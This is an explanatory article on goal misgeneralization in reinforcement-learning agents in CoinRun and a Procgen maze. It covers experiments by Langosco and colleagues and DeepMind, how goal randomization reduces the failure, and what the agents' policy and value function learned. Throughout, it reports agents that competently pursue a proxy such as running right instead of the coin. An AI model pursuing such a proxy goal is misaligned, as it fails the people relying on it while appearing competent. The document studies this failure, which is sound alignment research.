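# Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun and Procgen mazes, and how much goal randomization corrects it

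## The two games, the agents and the failure

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system, in conditions unlike those of its training, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard examples come from two small video games. In CoinRun, an agent (the program that picks the character's moves) was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. In new levels, it ran to the right-hand end even when the coin was elsewhere. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese always in the top-right corner kept going to that corner after the experimenters moved the cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported both results in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and presented them as the first empirical demonstrations of the problem.

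People had worried about this failure for some years before anyone demonstrated it. In 2019, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that someone demonstrate it in a real agent, and Langosco and colleagues credit him with the idea behind their maze. A team formed through AI Safety Camp took up the proposal. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) announced the first results that June in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, alongside a preprint, under the name "objective robustness". The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2022 used "goal misgeneralization" instead, a term Rohin Shah had suggested, partly because readers might confuse the older name with the separate problem of a badly written reward.

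### CoinRun and the maze

CoinRun is a much simpler platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are deadly saws, pacing enemies and chasms. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, who designed the game, rewarded only touching the coin (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps; a very good player needs between 50 and 500. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, the reward is 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, including running right.

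*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 games that includes the maze game and a revised CoinRun. In the maze game, the player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right and earns its reward by reaching the only piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and the game builds them with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells. It goes through the walls in random order and removes each one that separates two cells not yet connected by another route. The finished maze has no loops, so exactly one route joins any two cells. A mouse heading for the corner and a mouse heading for the cheese therefore follow the same route until they separate at some junction, unless one target lies on the way to the other.

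The experimenters changed the two games at different stages. CoinRun as published places the coin at the end of every level, and they moved it only for the test. Procgen's maze normally places the cheese at random, so they fixed it in the corner for training. The misleading regularity in CoinRun was therefore already part of a benchmark designed to measure generalization, and nobody had put it there to mislead agents.

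Both games generate their levels procedurally, meaning a program builds each level from a random number. This gives a practically endless supply of levels, which is meant to keep agents from memorizing them. When Cobbe and colleagues trained one type of network on 100 CoinRun levels, it solved 99.4% of those levels and 66.6% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the figures were 98.0% and 97.8%. In an earlier maze game by the same team, where the agent saw only its surroundings, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those mazes and 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

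### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. One playthrough of a level is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, or actor. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding the policy π that maximizes

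V_π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ ],

which is the sum of rewards one should expect when starting in situation s₀ and letting π choose every action a. The function V_π is the value function. Nobody knows it in advance, so the agent learns an estimate of it as it goes, and the part of the network that makes this estimate is the critic. Langosco and colleagues also discount delayed rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. A coin 50 steps away is then worth about 9.5, and one 500 steps away about 6.1, so training favours a quick route over a slow one, though not by much.

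Their training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent plays for a while with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates an advantage Â, roughly how much better things went than the critic had predicted, and then adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less. "Proximal" refers to a brake on this adjustment. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximizes the average of

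min( r·Â, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â ),

where "clip" cuts r off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the setting in these experiments, raising the probability of a good action beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain, which takes away the incentive for a large change in one update. The critic's estimates help to train the actor but do not choose the moves. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, this means that the actor can take actions that the critic rates as poor.

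The same kind of agent played both games. It takes one 64×64-pixel colour picture as input and outputs one of 15 actions. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture to pick out shapes and objects, feeds two separate branches, the actor and the critic. Langosco and colleagues took the design from an existing system called IMPALA, but they left out its memory and did not feed in earlier frames, so each move depends only on the current picture. If a coin scrolls out of view, the agent retains no information about it. The agent is not told that coins matter and receives only pixels and an occasional reward.

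Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, at the harder of Procgen's two difficulty settings. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the release note for the original CoinRun, gives an average of 100 steps per episode. At that rate, an agent would play about two million episodes, or about twenty per level. Cobbe and colleagues had found that Procgen agents need up to 10,000 levels before they play new levels as well as familiar ones. These agents trained on ten times that many, so memorization is a poor explanation for their failure.

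### Two ways to earn nothing

A new CoinRun level might have its coin on a ledge a third of the way along. In one episode, the character clears a chasm, jumps over a saw, runs past the coin, dodges two enemies and reaches the wall at the far end. In another episode on the same level, the character misjudges the first jump and falls into the chasm. Both episodes have a return of 0.

The first episode is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which the agent still acts competently but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The intended goal is whatever the training reward is given for (touching the coin or reaching the cheese), and a proxy goal is one that earned the same or nearly the same reward in training. The second episode is a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or moves aimlessly and reaches neither goal. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at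 where the character went, because the score alone is not enough. A third outcome complicates the count, because an agent heading for the wall sometimes touches the coin by accident and collects the full reward.

Langosco and colleagues give a formal version of the distinction too, building on a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. Take the path τ that a character followed, and compare two explanations of it. Perhaps it came from an "agent", something that pursues a reward function R. Or perhaps it came from a "device", a fixed rule d that maps what it observes to a move. Averaging over all candidate reward functions, and over all candidate rules, gives

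p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the weight that each candidate gets beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the test environment is low and, on average over its paths there, p_agt is larger than p_dev.

They tried the definition on a 20×20 grid with four kinds of path. The first two columns of numbers are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable path.

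| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest route to the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

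The definition sorts these cases correctly. But the paths came from rules the researchers wrote, not from trained networks, so the test shows only that the formula matches intuition on clean examples. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun and the mazes, the diagnosis is instead based on watching where the agent goes when the two goals are in different places.

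### Why a correct reward can teach the wrong goal

Both games reward the intended goal, which is reaching the coin in CoinRun and the cheese in the maze. The failure therefore differs from reward misspecification, in which an agent behaves badly but still scores well on the reward as written. In the test levels, the CoinRun agent scores badly on the same reward it was trained on.

The failure comes from the training levels, where the coin always sits next to the wall at the right-hand end and touching it ends the episode. An agent that simply goes right therefore touches the coin as reliably as one that goes for the coin, and collects the same reward of 10. PPO adjusts the network using the rewards received and the critic's predictions of them, neither of which favours one goal over the other, so more training on the same kind of level doesn't distinguish them. Other goals also fit the training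 data, such as "go to a tall wall that faces left", which Langosco and colleagues mention. Which goal a network learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that its architecture and training algorithm reach most readily.

To tell which goal an agent has learned, we need a distinguishing level, in which pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended one. Researchers who try to infer a person's goals from behaviour face the same difficulty. They cannot tell which of two goals the person has if both would lead to the same behaviour in every situation they observe.

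Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills. Otherwise, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves, which leads to capability failures on new levels. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not at test. Without such a proxy, an agent with high training reward can only have learned the intended goal, because whatever it pursues must correlate with that reward. The two conditions are not sufficient, since an agent might still learn to go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the conditions are weak, because nearly every practical problem calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Adding more levels of the same kind therefore helps agents learn robust skills but doesn't remove the proxy.

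The researchers expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, which would explain why the agent learns a proxy instead. A proxy may rely on simpler features, or on features the network tends to learn anyway. It may also give feedback more often than the intended goal does. The researchers compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced humans who care about food and love. For CoinRun, jbkjr and Langosco emphasize that the proxy requires simpler actions, because the agent can move as far right as possible without having to find a small yellow object and plan a way to it.

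These are expectations, and neither the post nor the paper measures simplicity or density directly. A result from Cobbe and colleagues does support the expectation for CoinRun. To find the score an agent can get without seeing the game, they trained agents with a blanked-out view, and in CoinRun these still averaged about 5 out of 10. An agent with no view and no memory can only repeat one fixed mixture of actions, presumably something close to "run right and jump", which is enough to collect about half the coins.

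The maze case is less certain. An agent that reliably reaches the corner must read the walls much as a cheese-seeking agent would, because pressing up and right does not get a mouse through a maze. A reader, adamShimi, raised this point in a comment on the 2021 post and suggested that fewer corrective examples might be enough where the proxy is only a little simpler than the intended goal. He noted that the CoinRun result seemed to contradict this, because the proxy there is much simpler and a few examples still had a large effect.

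### Two ways to move the goal

The obvious remedy is goal-position randomization, which places the coin or cheese at a random reachable spot to create levels that distinguish reaching the goal from reaching its usual location. Langosco and colleagues did this differently in the two games.

In some of the CoinRun training levels, the coin was placed anywhere the agent could reach. The share of such levels is the randomized fraction, α. At α = 2%, going right works perfectly in almost all training levels, and the coin may lie far from the end in only a few. Even this removed much of the misgeneralization. The 2021 post included this experiment.

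In the maze, the researchers moved the cheese in every training level, but only within a square goal region at the top-right corner. The region's sides ranged from 1 tile, which kept the cheese fixed in the corner, to 16 tiles. David Krueger, who joined the project after the preprint, proposed this version. Agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region used in training was quite large.

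The two results can't be compared on a single scale of randomization, because the 5×5 region and the 2% randomization put different pressure on the agent. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs right loses the whole reward when the coin is near the start of a level, unless it happens to touch the coin on its way. In the maze, a mouse that heads for the corner loses very little when the cheese is three tiles from the corner, provided that it searches nearby once it gets there. "Go to the corner, then find the cheese" therefore works in every maze with a small goal region, however many the agent plays, and fails only when the cheese is far away.

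## CoinRun with the coin moved in a small share of training levels

In the basic CoinRun experiment, the agent trains on 100,000 levels. The test levels differ only in that the generator puts the coin at a random spot within the character's reach, and the agent does not train on any such levels. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained from different random seeds all generally ignored the moved coin and carried on to the wall.

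The team also tried an agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it behaved the same way. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the Procgen paper, pointed out in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post that this agent had learned on the original CoinRun, whereas the modified levels came from Procgen's slightly different version, so the test levels looked unfamiliar in more ways than the position of the coin. Hilton still had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. It isn't possible to tell from these levels whether that means going right or going to the wall, though evidence from a later test with a wall the agent could pass through suggests going right.

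Part of the failure may come from missing skills. Running right never requires the agent to turn back or climb to a ledge off its route, so it may never have practised the moves needed to reach some of the test coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind paper, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is also capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment. They provisionally treat a model as capable if a little extra tuning would enable it to achieve that goal. The basic CoinRun experiment includes no such tuning. The best available evidence on whether missing skills explain the failure comes from training new agents of the same design with a few of the coins moved.

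### Moving the coin in 2% of levels or more

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different fraction α of its training levels. One agent had α = 0, as in the basic experiment, and the lowest nonzero fraction they report is 2%. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was always placed randomly.

They write that goal generalization was "greatly improved" when the coin was moved in 2% of training levels, and that more randomization helped further. They give the rates only in a plot. adamShimi, the reader who had commented on the complexity of the maze proxy, read the 2021 version of the plot as showing that 2% randomization cut the frequency of goal misgeneralization to a third.

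The plot shows how often agents reach the end without the coin (goal misgeneralization) and how often they die or get stuck (capability failure). Langosco and colleagues (2022) counted goal misgeneralization in the test levels, where the coin can be anywhere, and capability failures in the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end.

Measuring how often an agent dies or gets stuck in training levels is a reasonable way to check that it has learned to play the game. But the plot's other rate, how often the agent reaches the wall without the coin, comes from test levels, so the two can't be combined to calculate how often it collects the coin. Suppose an agent reaches the wall without the coin in 20% of test levels and dies or gets stuck in 10% of training levels. It doesn't necessarily collect the coin in the other 70% of test levels. Some test coins lie in dangerous places, so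 the agent might die or get stuck in 25% of test levels and collect the coin in only 55%.

This matters because agents trained with more randomization may die or get stuck more often. In the 2021 plot, adamShimi saw capability failures become more frequent as the randomized fraction rose. He suggested that the agent might see enough moved coins to learn that it should do something more complicated than run right, but too few to become good at it. jbkjr and Langosco had described the plot as a test in levels with randomized coins, so its capability failures may come from harder levels than those in the 2022 paper.

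Some of the drop in goal misgeneralization could therefore come from episodes in which the agent died on its way to the coin instead of running past it. But deaths are unlikely to explain most of the drop. For deaths alone to cut goal misgeneralization to a third, the agent would have to die in two-thirds of the episodes in which it used to reach the wall without the coin. The researchers attribute the drop to the agents learning to pursue the coin.

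### The invisible-coin baseline

Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent touches it by accident. The agent still sees the terrain and enemies, but the coin's position cannot influence its moves. An agent that has misgeneralized completely should miss visible coins at the same rate as this agent misses invisible ones.

Without this baseline, accidental contact with the coin could easily be mistaken for partial success. An agent that collects the coin in four test levels out of ten may have learned nothing about coins if accidental contact alone would produce that score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, makes a similar point about ordinary CoinRun levels at the easy setting, where a policy that picked its actions at random averaged 3.28 points out of 10.

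Even the agent trained at α = 0 had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than the baseline. It reached the wall without the coin less often than we would expect from an agent that couldn't see the coin.

One explanation is that the coin attracts the agent slightly. Every successful training episode ended with the character touching a coin, so the network may have learned to move towards a coin at close range, along with a much stronger tendency to go right. If so, training with 2% randomization could strengthen this weak attraction instead of having to create one.

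Other explanations involve no attraction to the coin. A coin in an unfamiliar place might confuse the agent and cause it to die or get stuck more often, which would lower the rate of goal misgeneralization even if the agent collected no more coins. The baseline might also be too high. Langosco and colleagues do not specify how it treats episodes in which the agent dies before reaching either the coin or the wall. If these count as missed coins, the baseline includes failures that the rate of goal misgeneralization leaves out.

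Shah and colleagues at DeepMind ran a similar test on their own CoinRun agents. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible. The team concluded that these agents got coins by running into them by chance on the way to the end. They measured average reward, which depends directly on the number of coins collected, so the result isn't affected by how deaths are classified. If a visible coin attracts such agents at all, the attraction in DeepMind's version was too weak to change the score noticeably.

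Both results could be right. The teams used different training algorithms, networks and rules for placing the coins. Unfamiliar coins may also have disrupted Langosco and colleagues' agents without attracting them, which would lower one measure and leave the other almost unchanged. "Ignores the coin" is a good description of what these agents mostly do, but the baseline doesn't rule out a weak response to it.

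### How much training 2% amounts to

At α = 2%, about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels have a randomly placed coin. On the earlier estimate of two million episodes per agent, about 40,000 episodes would take place in these levels. The number of useful examples is somewhat lower, since some of these coins land near the end of the level or directly in the agent's path.

It is unclear whether the same 2,000 levels keep their moved coins throughout training. Langosco and colleagues write that "2% of training levels" have randomly placed coins, which suggests that the same levels keep them. But they also describe the experiment as varying how often the coin is placed randomly, which would fit deciding anew in each episode whether to move it. adamShimi asked whether the team had chosen the randomized runs at random or always used the first or last ones, and nobody replied under the post.

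With a fixed set of levels, the agent would meet the same 2,000 randomly placed coins about 20 times each. If each episode instead had a 2% chance of a randomly placed coin, the 40,000 episodes with such coins would be spread over about 33,000 levels, because a level played 20 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33 of getting a random coin at least once. The agent would then play many levels both with the coin at the end and with it elsewhere. Since nothing else in the level changes, this would show particularly clearly that the reward depends on the coin.

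Moving the coin in 2% of training levels can change what an agent pursues, even though an agent that always runs right loses little reward. It loses at most 10 points in one episode out of fifty, or 0.2 points per episode on average, and less if it hits some coins by accident. In the other 98% of levels, going for the coin earns the same reward as going right, so training on those levels does little to undo a response to coins that the agent has begun to learn. The effect of the 2% can therefore accumulate over tens of thousands of episodes.

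Failures also last longer than successes, because touching the coin ends an episode but reaching the wall without it does not. Suppose that, in 100 episodes at α = 2%, the 98 ordinary ones last 100 steps each. If the agent misses the coin in the other two and waits at the wall until the 1,000-step limit, those two supply 2,000 of the 11,800 steps, or about 17%. By this estimate, levels with moved coins make up much more than 2% of the agent's early experience. However, most of the extra steps would show the same scene, with the character standing at a wall where there is no coin, so they probably teach the agent less than their number suggests.

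Every training set had 100,000 levels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of levels with a moved coin from the effect of their number. In a training set of a million levels, 2,000 moved coins would make up only 0.2%, and it is unknown whether that would be enough. The 2% figure should not be read as a threshold either, because the paper reports no share between 0 and 2%. A share of 0.5% might have worked almost as well or done nothing. In later grid-maze experiments, the threshold for ordinary training was about 10%, so there is no reason to expect the CoinRun figure to carry over to other games.

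The randomized training levels also resemble the test levels. Langosco and colleagues kept the agent from seeing the test environment during training in their other Procgen experiments, but they explicitly exempt this one. At α = 2%, the agent has met coins near the start, in the middle and near the end of levels. The experiment therefore measures how well agents learn from rare examples of the test situation, which is easier than extending a goal to a situation with no examples. The agents also trained on the randomized levels from the beginning, and an agent that has already spent 200 million steps learning to run right might need more of them.

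For this type of agent, trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels, moving the coin in 2% of levels from the start of training removes much of the goal misgeneralization, and moving it in more levels removes more. The researchers did not claim that 2% prevents the failure entirely, and if adamShimi's reading of the plot is right, some of the failure remains.

### Coins moved a short way in most levels

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reproduced the failure and tried a different kind of variation. They allowed the coin to move in every level, but only within a certain distance of the right-hand end. Their program chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid. They varied how far left the coin could be, both in training and in testing, and recorded the average reward for the different combinations.

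The main result concerns agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level. The possible positions were 10% of the level's length apart, so the coin was presumably 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. If these positions were equally likely, the coin was short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels.

These agents differed from the original ones in several ways. Shah and colleagues trained them with V-MPO, another algorithm that uses a critic to help train an actor. Their network had a memory, so it could in principle remember a coin that had gone out of view. They used almost 100 million levels for training and kept later ones for evaluation. The published scores are averages over 10 random seeds. For each seed, the team selected the version with the best average reward during training and ran it for 1,000 episodes.

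When the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, the agents again ran to the end and typically ignored coins in the middle. Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun therefore doesn't depend on PPO, on a network without memory or on a training set of only 100,000 levels, and it persisted with a thousand times as many levels.

The agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level did much better. They collected coins anywhere in the level, including the first 80%, where they had never encountered one in training. Shah and colleagues write that more varied coin positions prevented goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. This is a stronger claim than Langosco and colleagues make for moving the coin in 2% of training levels, and it refers to a different experiment.

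*Goal Misgeneralization*, the website that accompanies the DeepMind paper, has recordings of both kinds of agent. The agent trained with a fixed coin dodges monsters and obstacles, runs to the end and earns nothing when the time runs out. The agent trained on the rightmost 20% dodges just as well and picks up the coin wherever it is. The team chose these clips to illustrate the behaviour, but it also published randomly selected clips under the title *coinrun videos* and describes the same two patterns there.

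The two teams varied the training levels in almost opposite ways:

| | Sweep from 2% upwards | Rightmost 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of training levels with the coin away from the end | About 2% at the lowest setting | About two-thirds |
| Possible coin positions in training | Any reachable place | The last fifth of the level |
| Coin positions new to the agent at test | None in principle | The first four-fifths of the level |
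| Training levels | 100,000 | Almost 100 million |
| Measure of success | How often the agent reaches the end without the coin | Average reward out of 10 |

In DeepMind's arrangement, the coin is short of the end in two-thirds of the levels, so an agent that always runs right could lose up to 6.7 points per episode on average, compared with 0.2 points at α = 2%. The actual losses would be smaller in both cases because the agent would sometimes touch the coin by accident, perhaps especially in DeepMind's levels, where the coin always rests on a surface. Still, getting the coin and reaching the end would lead to different rewards much more often during DeepMind's training. This makes it less surprising that the DeepMind agents stopped relying on the end of the level.

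It is more surprising that they then collected coins in the first 80% of the level. A likely explanation is that CoinRun's view scrolls with the character, so a coin on a ledge near the start can look much like one on a ledge near the end. An agent that has learned to approach any coin that comes into view does not need to know how far along the level it is. The agents may therefore have seen similar images in training, even though the coin positions in the test were new.

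The average reward does not show how the agents found the coins. An agent could also run to the end, find no coin there and search on the way back, at least in levels where it can return. It would still earn the full 10 points, because the score does not fall with delay.

The results also do not show which kind of variety is more efficient, because the experiments differed in algorithm, network and number of levels as well as in coin placement. A direct comparison would keep the first three fixed and train one agent with a few coins spread over the whole level and another with many coins near the end. It would also count how often each agent got the coin, died or reached the wall without the coin in the same test levels.

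In both experiments, the researchers knew in advance which feature of the levels to vary. According to Shah and colleagues, a core difficulty with using more diverse training data as a general remedy is that designers have to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before they deploy a system. In CoinRun, the missing kind was easy to identify once someone had moved the coin and watched the agent run past it.

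## What the CoinRun agent's policy and value function had learned

An agent that runs past coins could have learned either of two proxy goals, going right or heading for the tall wall at the end of every level. Moving the coin does not show which one it learned, because the wall still stands at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by letting the character run through the wall.

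| What the agent pursues | Coin moved to an earlier ledge | End wall made permeable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Going right | Runs past the coin | Runs through the wall and keeps going |
| Reaching the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
| Reaching the coin (the intended goal) | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin, wherever it is |

The character's behavior reflects only what the policy, which picks the moves, has learned. The value function, which predicts future reward, might have learned something else, so the researchers examined its output separately.

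### What raises the predicted reward

Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's average output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The average output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The result at the end of the level is the most informative. Halfway through, an image without a coin is no reason to predict a low reward, since the coin may lie further on. By the end wall, the character has presumably passed the coin, and a policy that only runs right will never collect it, so the value function's prediction should fall close to zero. A high prediction at a wall with no coin is therefore wrong even as a forecast of what this particular agent will earn.

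The comparison does not rule out a small response to coins. Effects can cancel out in an average, for example if a coin raises the prediction on some ledges and lowers it on others.

The researchers made attribution maps to find out which parts of the image the predicted reward, V, depends on. Each map shows the gradient ∂V/∂xᵢ, which is how much V would change if xᵢ, the brightness of pixel i, increased slightly. They averaged the result over the colour channels, scaled each map by its largest value and blurred it to make objects easier to see. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin in both training and test levels. Coins, enemies and saws stood out occasionally.

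Each map also colors pixels blue if they push the prediction up and red if they push it down. Langosco and colleagues warn against reading blue as "good for the agent", because saws sometimes appeared to have a positive influence. They relied on the size of the gradient alone and concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already found the same problem with signs in *Understanding RL Vision*. Their best guess was that it arises when features always appear together, such as coins and long walls at the end of a level. Suppose the predicted chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total in every training level,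 but in the second case the map would show the wall as lowering the chance of success.

Moving the coin would distinguish the two cases, because a coin alone on a ledge would add 1 point in the first and 3 in the second. In the 950 images, a coin added nothing noticeable at any stage, so nearly all the credit in the value function seems to have gone to the wall or to something else about the end of the level.

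### A coin detector in an ordinary CoinRun agent

In 2020, Hilton and colleagues examined the network of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and found that it did register coins. The agent failed only about one level in 200. Langosco and colleagues later ran the same published agent in levels where the coin had been moved, and it ignored the coins.

The study concentrated on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. The researchers began with a method called integrated gradients. A plain gradient measures sensitivity only at the layer's actual level of activity, and that sensitivity may be different at lower levels. Integrated gradients instead scale the activity up from zero in small steps and add up the effects on the prediction along the way. If A is the layer's activity for a picture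 and F is the rest of the network, the attribution is

A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with the layer silenced, so the method accounts for the whole difference.

The researchers then used non-negative matrix factorization to condense the layer's 32 channels into a few recurring patterns. They looked up the game pictures that activated each pattern most strongly. One pattern responded to saws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the predicted chance of success, and enemies usually lowered it.

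The coin pattern also activated by mistake at one point, when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall. The predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one time step, too briefly to affect the agent's behaviour.

Coins never appeared in the left half of the picture during training, because the character is always in the centre and the coin was always ahead of it. It is therefore unclear how well the pattern would detect a coin behind the character, where one can end up when coins are moved.

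To check their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights by hand so that it no longer received a chosen pattern, then tested each edited network on 10,000 levels. If a pattern detected saws, removing it should make the agent run into saws without affecting its other skills. The table gives the share of levels that each version failed, by cause.

| Version | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other causes |
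| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits did what the researchers expected. Deaths from right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, but enemies can change direction. The agent died far more often when saws were invisible than when it lacked the saw pattern, so it had other ways of detecting saws (last row). Further editing made the agent at most about 50% blind to saws without damaging its other abilities.

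This is stronger evidence than an attribution map, because it shows that the policy uses these patterns to avoid hazards. But both edits concerned hazards. Removing the coin pattern would have tested whether the policy used it for anything. The network could detect coins, but the policy probably made little use of the coin pattern, at least away from the end of the level, since the same agent ran past moved coins.

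In 2021, the CoinRun team applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to levels with moved coins. Coins generally no longer increased the predicted reward, and no pattern identified them independently of their surroundings. They appeared in several patterns, some of which also contained saws or coloured ground. The team considered these results somewhat inconclusive.

Hilton pointed out that the team had used the modified levels both to choose the most important patterns and to measure their influence, so the original coin pattern might have kept some influence, but too little for the team to choose it. If its influence did fall, the pattern might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might give its response less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

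*Understanding RL Vision* also proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun varies the positions of objects, and the researchers found interpretable features for objects. But the game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the features for those were hard to interpret.

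To test whether training on more levels makes an agent's features easier to interpret, researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features made sense. On average, they rated about 20% of features as interpretable with 100 training levels, 35% with 3,000 and 84% with 100,000. At those three training sizes, the agents completed about 63%, 90% and 99% of new levels.

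The ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They describe the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain how an agent can have a clear coin detector and still ignore coins. Varied layouts favored a network that could recognize objects anywhere on the screen. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so nothing in training required the agent to treat the coin and the end as separate targets.

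Later studies of CoinRun agents have asked other questions. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) made similar maps for five kinds of agent and reported that one rewarded for curiosity came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects. But each agent trained on only 10 levels for a million steps, and the coin stayed in its usual place at the end of the level, so a map that highlights it does not show whether the agent would turn aside for a coin elsewhere. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) used 3,000 CoinRun agents, each trained on 20 levels, to predict from a network's weights how well it would play new levels. That score measures competence in ordinary levels, where both goals earn the same reward.

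### Running through the end wall

Langosco and colleagues got clearer evidence about the policy from test levels with a permeable wall. The character reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it kept moving right and passed through. If the cases were independent, the true exception rate is unlikely to be above about 2.6%.

The value function did not match this behaviour. In the episode the researchers present as typical, the predicted reward peaked around time step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. An agent acting on these predictions would have stayed there or come back after passing through the wall.

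Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to assign high value to the wall. They call the policy's target "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because moving right stood in for reaching the wall, which stood in for reaching the coin.

The agent's failure to stop at the wall is better evidence for this than its failure to return. Once the character has passed through the wall, the wall is on its left, where it never was in training. A policy that recognized the wall only when it was ahead would therefore keep running, even if it aimed to reach the wall. But the view was familiar from training until the last moment, so a policy with that aim should at least have slowed down, unless it had never learned how.

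In training, the character touched the coin just before the wall and the episode ended, so the agent never had to practise stopping. The test therefore shows that the wall does not hold the agent back, but it can't show that the agent is aiming for anything further to the right. The agent may have learned only to keep running right until the episode ends, which would fit the behaviour equally well.

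### Why the two parts can disagree

The policy and the value function share a convolutional network that processes the image, but each has its own layers on top. The policy only has to select the next move, which in most CoinRun scenes is some combination of running right and jumping, whether the coin is 50 steps away or 500. The value function has to produce different outputs for these two distances, because discounting makes the nearer coin worth more.

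The wall may affect the value function more than the policy because seeing it means a reward is only moments away, which is very useful for predicting reward. It is much less useful for choosing a move, because the best move is still to go right. Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the policy and the value function to their different inductive biases, but did not test the specific explanation given here.

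*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The agent can act well knowing only whether the current part is defective, but to predict future reward it needs to know how many parts remain.

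In this example, the information each task needs is not enough for the other. An agent that knew only how many parts remained could not tell good parts from bad ones, so its best policy would be to reject every part to avoid an early end. Garcin and colleagues infer that a shared set of features will generally not be ideal for both tasks.

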